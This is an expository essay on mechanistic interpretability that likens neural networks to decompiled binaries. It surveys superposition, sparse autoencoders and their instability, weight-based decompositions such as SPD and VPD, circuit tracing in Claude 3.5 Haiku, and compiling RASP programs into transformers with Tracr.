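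Larger spaces have much more room. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove how many features can be active before a read-out of this kind fails to identify them. For *n* features with well-spread directions in *d* dimensions, the read-out almost always succeeds with up to order *d*/log *n* active features if those features are random. If it has to succeed for every possible combination, the guarantee for the most evenly spread directions is of order √*d*. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, these numbers are about 300 and 64. The smaller number is probably more relevant to how a network behaves on unusual inputs.

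In ordinary memory, unlike in the toy model, writing to one variable doesn't add 0.31 to the next one. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks. The pentagon in particular may appear only when all features are equally common and important.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

The most popular way to look for features in superposition is to train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector *x* from the model under study, turns it into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

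`z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)`

`x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec`

`L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_j|`

Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the matching column of `W_dec` is the direction of a candidate feature. The set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. The first term of the loss *L* penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity in the latents, weighted by λ. Some newer versions, such as TopK, drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents for each vector. Dictionaries are large. One typical SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, has 73,728 latents.

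After training, people or language models look at the texts that activate a latent and try to describe what those texts have in common. Many latents have clear descriptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single latent that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels. SAEs work on unlabelled activations. Engineers have used them to debug deployed models, and biologists have used one to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

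A reverse engineer would find it odd that an SAE divides up memory using only an enormous number of snapshots of it, and not the instructions that read and write it. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether this is enough to find the variables.

### Good reconstruction, missing features

One test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with a 16-million-latent SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. By this measure, the SAE leaves out a lot that the model uses.

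Even accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. To check, researchers need a case where they already know the features, such as synthetic data or a transformer compiled from a human-written program. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of real features. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions the SAEs recovered were common ones, which weakens the hope that SAEs will reveal behaviour nobody has seen.

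Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar gap in *SynthSAEBench*, which uses larger synthetic data with related and nested features. One design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried SAEs whose directions or activation patterns they fixed at random values or kept close to them. On real language models, these did about as well as normal SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted a latent's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. The version kept close to its random start could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which left it room to learn something and makes the comparison slightly less damning. Still, the comparison shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

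The tests also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard collection of SAE tests and found that two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. When he compared close variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between them, and four of those seven measure reconstruction.

### Why two runs disagree

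Two decompilers given the same binary may produce different placeholder names, but both will generally show that `adder2` keeps a four-byte value at `-0x4(%rbp)`. SAEs are much less consistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the latents to get the best overall match, and counted a latent as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared, though many of the rest had sensible descriptions.

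*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the best reply so far. The researchers trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Deleting them did little harm to reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

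The unstable latents also tended to fall in the same lower-dimensional part of the space in every run. Different runs can find the same plane but describe it with different directions, just as one person might describe positions on a map by north and east and another by north-east and south-east. In a binary, this would be like finding the same record but dividing it into different fields. When Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 synthetic features in a shared plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents they learned for the 20 kept changing. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

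Training on more data makes SAE latents more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference by then. Looser matches can mean very little. In another design, one such match paired a latent for medical words with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8 per cent.

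*Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to the encoder and decoder being free to learn separate directions, and presents a training method that makes runs agree significantly better. Runs can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it is still somewhat informative. On a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, SAEs still produced latents with plausible descriptions, but hardly any were stable.

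### Does understanding require separate parts?

All this work is based on Olah's premise that nobody can understand a network without dividing its activations into independently understandable parts. He thinks a program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one with no coherent variables in its memory would be terrifying.

Olah allows one exception, for transformers without MLP layers, where researchers can describe much of the computation in terms of input and output tokens alone. The Jane Street puzzle suggests another. Alex recognised MD5 before he knew what the neurons in the middle stood for, though he needed their meanings to find the bug. Recognising a familiar algorithm can replace much of the decomposition, but it doesn't help with an algorithm nobody has seen, or with the places where a network departs from a familiar one.

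The word "independently" also means only that the premise requires parts someone can describe separately, even if they vary together. In the loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, the counter determines the running total at every step, but people can still say what each variable is for.

One objection is that features aren't directions at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week lie around a ring, and colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation along the curve from one value to the next changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does. A ring needs at least two dimensions, and neither coordinate means much by itself.

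An SAE can represent a ring, such as the days of the week, in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole ring, or many latents can each cover a short stretch, such as midweek or the weekend. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, which scatters one concept over many latents. This would help explain why training runs disagree, since there are many equally good ways to divide a ring into stretches. It would also help explain why turning up a single latent often fails to steer a model, because doing so pushes the activation off the ring.

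This is a strong objection to treating every latent as a variable, but a much weaker one to Olah's premise, because a ring can be a variable too. Programmers routinely store a point as a record of two numbers and think of it as one thing. Bhalla and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and want to use whole geometric objects as the units of interpretability. Their method groups latents that tend to fire together, or tend not to. It recovered the known shapes in synthetic data, though they warn that it is less reliable on real SAEs.

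The harder objection is that the parts depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The training loss is lower with the combined latents. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, representing a blue square with both adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single latent of length 1 pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ.

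Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real models by training new SAEs on the dictionaries of existing ones. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so by Bereska and Gavves's definition it wasn't a feature. Using small dictionaries doesn't solve the problem, because larger ones also contained latents with information the small ones had missed. Leask and colleagues doubt that simply making SAEs bigger will produce one correct list of features, and suggest choosing whichever size suits the task.

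Software can raise the same question. A programmer might store colour and shape in two bytes, or as one number from 0 to 8. A reverse engineer would look at how the code uses that number. If the program keeps dividing it by three and using only the quotient, colour is a separate variable. An SAE's loss doesn't account for how later layers use the activations, so the dependence on dictionary size may come partly from the method. Sharkey and colleagues similarly object that SAEs describe what a network's mechanisms act on, not the mechanisms themselves, and some researchers now try to split the weights into parts instead. But nobody has shown that looking at the weights would always give a single answer.

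### Where the notion of a variable holds

Networks do seem to have something like variables. The latents that turn up in nearly every run account for most of the reconstruction, and some directions and curves can be read and changed with fairly predictable effects. But their boundaries are less sharp than those of the four bytes of `a`. The processor reads exactly those four bytes, whatever the rest of memory contains, whereas reading a feature in superposition also picks up a little of everything else that is active.

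A decompiler also has to account for every instruction, but an SAE leaves part of the activation unreconstructed. Sharkey and colleagues report that much of this remainder is predictable from the original activation, so it isn't just noise and probably contains structure that the dictionary missed.

An incomplete set of variables may be good enough for someone like Yona, who wants to find the mechanism behind one behaviour. Paulo and Belrose recommend thinking of SAE features in roughly this way. But an incomplete set isn't enough for those who hope to list every feature in a model and so establish, for instance, that it will never lie. Combining runs doesn't quickly produce a complete list. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the same layer of a small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

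## What counts as a function or as control flow in a network

Someone who knew what every direction in a network represents would still need to work out how the network uses those directions. In a decompiled program, that information is in the instructions, the functions that group them, and the branches and loops that determine which instructions run. A transformer has rough equivalents of instructions, functions and branches, but not of loops.

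### Instructions, functions and calls

A single weight is the closest thing a network has to an instruction. Olah notes that if activations split cleanly into features, each weight would connect two of them, as the weights of a car-detecting neuron connect it to wheel and window detectors. A processor executes its instructions one after another, but a layer applies all of its weights at once, so the only order in a network is the order of its layers.

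Functions are harder to locate in a network than in a binary. Code in a binary usually reaches a function through a `call` instruction, so a disassembler can list where most functions begin. A transformer has no calls, since every head and neuron runs on every input. Sharkey and colleagues report that heads, like neurons, are often polysemantic, so a head can't be assumed to be a single function. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are parts of the network's computation graph that suffice for a given behaviour and can span several layers.

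### An induction head worked by hand

The standard example is the induction head, which depends on another head in an earlier layer. Given the text "Then Ada Byron thanked Ada", with one token per word, the two heads should predict "Byron".

A head works out where to attend by comparing a query from the current position *i* with a key from every position *j* up to and including *i*:

`s_ij = (W_Q·x_i) · (W_K·x_j)`

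`A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)`

`W_Q` and `W_K` are two more weight matrices, and `A_ij` is the share of attention that appeared in Elhage and colleagues' formula for a head. At position 5, the induction head would compute something like this:

| Position | Token | Token copied from the position before | Score from position 5 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Then | Then | 0 | 0.0003 |
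| 2 | Ada | Then | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | Byron | Ada | 8 | 0.999 |
| 4 | thanked | Byron | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | Ada | thanked | 0 | 0.0003 |

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, produces the third column. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies the token there into a spare part of the current position's stream. Position 1 has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) write this rule as `k == q-1` in a version of RASP, a small programming language whose select and aggregate operations mirror attention.

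The induction head takes its query from the current token and its keys from the copied tokens. The query at position 5 is "Ada", and only position 3 has "Ada" in the third column. The scores of 8 and 0 are made up, but real heads need a gap of about that size. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, position 3 gets 2,981/2,985 of the attention. The head therefore copies "Byron" and raises the score of "Byron" as the next token. If a match scored only 2, position 3 would get 65 per cent of the attention, and the head would copy a blend of all five tokens.

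A programmer would write this as a search for the last place where "Ada" occurred, followed by a `return`. If the text has mentioned both Ada Byron and Ada Smith, the program returns one surname, while the head splits its attention about evenly and raises the scores of both.

The two heads communicate only through the residual stream. The previous-token head writes to certain directions, and the induction head's `W_K` reads from them. This is a bit like the convention that a function's first argument arrives in `%rdi`, and writing to directions that a later head reads is the closest equivalent to a function call. But each network learns its own convention in training, whereas compilers for the same system share one.

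### Branches

A conditional jump makes the processor skip some instructions. A transformer can't skip operations, but it can cancel their effect by multiplying by zero. When ReLU sets a neuron's activation to zero, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, which is a fair equivalent of a branch not taken.

Attention can combine conditions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts. One part of the queries in the second layer responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one part of the keys responds to "it". This pair's contribution to a head's attention score is the product of three numbers: how strongly the verb part responds at the current position, how well the two parts line up in that head, and how strongly the "it" part responds at the earlier position.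 The product is zero if either response is zero, so the pair works like an `if` with two conditions. The verb part responds to most linking verbs, but it usually affects the model's output only when they follow words like "it", "there" or "here", and not in "she is".

The condition is imprecise. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A second key part, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "it", does much of the same job. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have better detectors, but they haven't checked.

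Some branches look more like a setting that changes the whole program. In an example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it correctly gave 3√3. The researchers proposed a circuit as a partial explanation for the difference.

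### Why a single pass has no loop

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both *a* and *b*:

```c
int gcd(int a, int b) {
    while (b != 0) {
        int r = a % b;
        a = b;
        b = r;
    }
    return a;
}
```

The `%` gives the remainder after division. The loop runs three times for 48 and 18, and nine times for 89 and 55. One pass through a transformer can't vary its number of repetitions in this way, because every input goes through the same number of layers. A network could use a few layers for each repetition, as a compiler does when it writes out a loop's repetitions, but some inputs would need more repetitions than the network had layers for.

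Some loops don't need this kind of depth. A program that counts commas goes through the text one character at a time, but each character can be checked independently. A single attention head can do the same work in parallel by attending equally to all positions and computing the fraction that are commas.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that limits what a transformer can compute if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Any such transformer is equivalent to a formula in first-order logic with an added "for most positions", and the same formula applies to texts of any length. Counting commas is easy to express this way, but tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is impossible, on a standard assumption in complexity theory. In practice, a deep model could still handle quite long lists by combining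 neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Each extra step roughly doubles the length it can handle.

Language models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. A few lines of ordinary code run the model, append the token it chooses to the text, and run it again, until it chooses a token that means "stop". The model can follow Euclid's algorithm this way by writing "18, 12", then "12, 6", then "6, 0", using one or more passes per round. The loop is in the surrounding code, its exit condition is the stop token, and its variables are in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input.

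Generating text one token at a time makes a model easier to decompile in one way, because a long calculation has to leave much of its working in the text. Each pass can read activations stored at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits. However, the model may not use the words in that text in their ordinary sense.

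### Copies, shared weights and backups

One copy of a function can serve a whole program because any code can call it. A network can't return to an earlier layer within a single forward pass, so a routine it uses at two depths has to exist twice. Bushnaq and colleagues found previous-token attention in both the second and fourth layers of their model. In the fourth, it helps predict the closing bracket in `< u , v >`. Compilers also duplicate functions when they copy them into the places that call them, but those copies come from the same source. Two copies in a network have different weights, and someone has to discover that they do the same thing.

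The routine in the second layer is also spread across several heads. One head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it the previous-token head. But the same pair of query and key parts has weight in several heads, and when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the stream, so sharing the routine may let them carry more of it forward than one head could.

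Routines can also share weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) studied a toy network with 50 neurons that learned to compute 100 functions, one for each input. With one function per neuron, the network could have computed only 50 of them, so it spread every function over several neurons and used every neuron for several functions. Some bytes of `adder2` can similarly be decoded in two ways, but the processor only ever uses one reading, while the toy network uses all the functions its neurons share.

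Backup heads, which take over when other heads are disabled, cause a different problem. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some early heads mark "John" as repeated, later heads use this to steer attention away from that name, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name. When the researchers disabled the name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had done little before began to copy the name.

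Software with a backup routine normally tests whether the main routine has failed, and a decompiler would show that test. A network can compensate for a missing component without such a test. Before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard length. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 3, and everything else adds up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the part from everything else has length 0.8. Without the head, that part has length 1. Every other contribution has grown by a quarter, although the components that produced them behaved the same. This effect is unlikely to explain everything Wang and colleagues saw.

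### Splitting the weights into parts

If heads and neurons aren't the functions, a method might find the functions in the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that this is a natural place to look because training writes mechanisms into the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of parts. Each part should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few parts as possible. For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single part to hold that fact, and deleting that part should change nothing on inputs where the fact doesn't matter.

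APD is expensive, since every part is as large as the network. It also needs someone to say in advance how many parts are active at once. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the paper with the 100 functions, avoids both problems. It breaks each weight matrix *W* into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u*:

`W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ`

A second network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, as a number `g_c` from 0 to 1. SPD then runs the original network with weakened pieces:

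`W' = Σ_c m_c·u_c·v_cᵀ`, where each `m_c` is a random number between `g_c` and 1

Training keeps the output close to the original while pushing every `g_c` towards zero. An important piece therefore stays at full strength, and the network must give the same answer whether an unimportant piece is present, partly present or absent.

On the toy model that stores five features in a pentagon, SPD found exactly five pieces, one for each feature. On the network with 100 functions, it split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function, but grouped all the outgoing weights into one large piece. APD had split the outgoing weights into about 100 pieces too. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They are probably right, but two closely related methods still gave different answers about where a function ends in a network with a single MLP layer.

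The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values of `m_c` that damage the output most. This is meant to rule out decompositions that reproduce all the outputs with one custom-made piece for every training text, which would reveal nothing about the network. If the unneeded pieces can be present in any mixture, they would add up and ruin the output. The objective also keeps the random test, penalises pieces for being important at all and for being important often, and shrinks whatever the pieces leave unexplained.

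Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position. Keeping only those raised the model's prediction error to its level about 12 per cent of the way through training, so the pieces miss a fair amount. The worst-case test also has limits. A short search for harmful mixtures did moderate damage, but one sixteen times as long made the output unrecognisable. The researchers argue that complete robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit tiny leftovers in unused circuits, but they would like much more robustness than they have achieved.

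One complaint about SAEs is that their features depend on the size of the dictionary. But when Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD up to eight times as much capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly stricter count), while the number of features in comparable activation-based methods grew with capacity. A steady count is what one would expect if the weights had a natural division, though it doesn't prove that each run finds the same pieces.

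The pieces make a mechanism easier to find, but it may still be large. For the prediction of `>` after `< u , v`, a graph of 14 pieces gives the right answer when all the others are absent, but fails completely under the worst-case test. For the easier-looking prediction straight after `u`, the graph that passes this test has 162 pieces. These graphs only show which pieces influence which, and nobody could run one in place of the network, as one can run decompiled code in place of the original program.

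Bushnaq and colleagues also tried patching the model, much as a reverse engineer changes a few bytes in a program. They changed the output of one piece of the model so that it would finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they admit they picked an easy case.

VPD has not done well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, gave a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 22 per cent of the time with VPD's pieces and 57 per cent with pieces from their own method. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Their method switches each piece on with a feature of the activations, much like an SAE's, and checks the matrix's output instead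 of the whole model's. It drops VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any mixture, so it may well bring back some of the problems of SAEs.

Cao and colleagues also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered much of the Mary and John circuit. In one induction head, a query piece responds to names and a key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. In the Ada Byron example, however, the key has to record which name came before. The key piece the method found records only that some name did, so the method has located the routine without fully separating its argument, the specific name.

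### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence about routines in a production language model comes from circuit tracing, which starts from activations. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its features read the stream at one layer and help to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with these features, add error terms to make up the difference, keep the original attention patterns, and draw a graph of which features raise or lower which others. Without the error terms, an 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced chose the same next token as the original only half the time. Learned features may not be necessary, since *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues showed that circuits of ordinary neurons are about as sparse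 as circuits of SAE latents.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas activate and combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". In code this would be `capital(state("Dallas"))`. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", so the second step does seem to accept different arguments. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that the step has something like an argument type. But the model also reaches the answer through a shortcut alongside these two steps.

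Some evidence also suggests that a network can use one routine for several purposes. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and another in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It is active for 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. The feature is more like an entry in a lookup table than a procedure for addition, but the model reuses it much as a program reuses a function. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set up such reuse deliberately. They took a small model that could add six-digit numbers, copied its attention heads and MLPs into a larger model, and trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the inserted circuits for both addition and subtraction, much as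 a program uses a linked library.

Lindsey and colleagues also found planning. Before the model writes a line that has to rhyme with "grab it", it activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Changing these features at that point changes the last word of the new line. The plan isn't in the text, so later passes must get it from the stored activations. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

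These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns are computed. In the Ada Byron example, a graph could show that "Byron" came from position 3, but not how the head selected position 3, which is most of what an induction head does. Each graph covers only one prompt, so it is closer to a debugger's record of a single run than to the code of a function. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues tried interpreting those instead. Interference between features often made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs, though the approach worked for the addition of small numbers.

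## Compiling human-written programs into transformers with RASP and Tracr

When somebody decompiles a trained network, they have no original program to check the result against. A circuit-tracing graph can look sensible and still be wrong. Some researchers therefore write a program, compile it into the weights of a transformer, and test whether interpretability methods can recover it.

### RASP, a language for transformers

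Compiling programs into transformers requires a language whose programs can all be implemented as transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed one, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They wanted an abstract model of transformers like the one that finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states, provide for older networks that read a text one symbol at a time.

A RASP program works on whole sequences and never changes their length. It starts with `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hey", `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. Weiss and colleagues call such a variable an s-op, short for sequence operator, because strictly speaking it is a function that produces a sequence for any input.

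Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP layer does, so `indices + 1` is 1, 2, 3. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together mirror an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions. This program reverses its input:

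```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, so position 0 selects position 2 and receives its "y". Every position selects exactly one position, so there is nothing to average, and the result is "yeh".

Even computing `length` requires an attention head. The program selects all positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. For "hey", the average is 1/3, and an elementwise operation inverts it to get 3.

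RASP leaves out things a transformer can't do. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, and `select` evaluates each pair of positions independently of the other pairs.

A RASP program also predicts how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best runs scored above 99.5 per cent on seven of them. When they removed one of the two layers from the reversing network, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 per cent. Removing a layer barely reduced accuracy on sorting. The smaller sorting network apparently counted how often each letter occurs, a shortcut that works with a small alphabet and that the human programmers hadn't used.

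A network of the right size may still run a different program. In the trained reversing network, the second-layer head attended just as `flip` specifies. The RASP program finds the text's length by attending evenly to the whole text in the first layer, but the network's first-layer head attended more to the last position. On three harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues got networks to follow the RASP programs more closely by also penalising them during training for attending to the wrong positions.

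### From a program to weights in six steps

Weiss and colleagues did not produce actual weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it gives:

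| Position | `tokens` | `is_x` | Positions that `prevs` selects | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns this program into weights as follows:

1. It traces the program into a graph, in which `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each variable could take. It can do this because the user chooses the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With four positions, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
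3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built parts. `is_x` becomes an MLP. The other two lines become an attention head, with `select` determining where the head attends (`W_Q` and `W_K`) and `aggregate` determining what it copies (`W_V` and `W_O`).
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each part comes after everything it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and assembles the parts into a whole transformer.
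6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

Before the last step, Tracr represents the model in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every direction has a label such as `is_x`. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language. The final matrices contain only numbers, but the compiler's annotations still record what each dimension stands for, much like the symbol table an ordinary compiler leaves in a binary.

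The residual stream of the finished model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: one for each possible token, one for each position, and a constant that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Two of the model's four layers, the first attention layer and the last MLP layer, do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always begin with attention and this program needs an MLP first.

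Softmax, the formula that turns scores into shares of attention, never gives a position exactly zero, whereas `select` is all or nothing. Tracr approximates `select` by multiplying the scores by 100. A selected position then outweighs an unselected one by a factor of exp(100), or about 10⁴³, compared with 2,981 in the Ada Byron example. The head has to attend somewhere even when the program selects nothing, so every text begins with a special start token to receive that attention.

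The start token also helps with counting. Attention heads average values and can't add them up, so to count the positions that a `select` has picked, Tracr makes the head attend to those positions and the start token, and copy a 1 from the start token only. With *w* positions selected, the head returns 1/(1 + *w*), and an MLP computes *w* from that. In "hello", each "l" selects both "l"s, so the head returns 1/3 and the MLP computes 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2.

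### Why each variable gets its own dimensions

A Tracr model stores each variable in directions at right angles to those of every other variable. Writing to `is_x` therefore can't change `frac_prevs`, and a head that reads `is_x` picks up no other variable. Each hand-built part works the same way whatever else the program contains, so Tracr can translate each operation separately.

Tracr wastes a lot of space because a variable keeps its dimensions through every layer, even if only one layer uses it. Ordinary compilers waste much less because they reuse a register as soon as they can.

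Trained networks don't keep their variables apart like this. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. Its variables also lie along the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can find one by looking at the right coordinate. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that rotating the stream would hide the variables, but a rotation wouldn't make them overlap.

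### Squeezing a compiled network

To get overlap, Lindner and colleagues forced compiled models into fewer dimensions. A matrix *W* compresses the stream whenever a layer writes to it, and the transpose of *W* expands it again whenever a layer reads. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, with the loss

`L = L_out + Σ_i ‖h_i − ĥ_i‖²`

`L_out` penalises wrong answers. The second term penalises differences between layer *i*'s output in the original model, `h_i`, and in the compressed one, `ĥ_i`, so training also rewards keeping the original computation.

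The model for `frac_prevs` shrank from 14 dimensions to six without getting noticeably worse. Since Lindner and colleagues knew what all 14 dimensions meant, they could see what happened to each. With eight dimensions, the compressed model had dropped the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. It mostly kept separate dimensions for `frac_prevs`, `is_x` and the input for "x". The positions went into superposition. This fits the earlier toy models, because each token has only one position, so the features for different positions are never active together.

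`is_x` and the input for "x" also shared some of their space, which does little harm because they carry nearly the same information. The five features in the toy model's pentagon were independent, so none of them shared space for this reason. In a program, one variable is usually computed from another, and Lindner and colleagues suggest studying how such dependence affects superposition.

They also tried principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Like an SAE, it does not account for how later layers use the activations, and it did not single out the variables the program needs.

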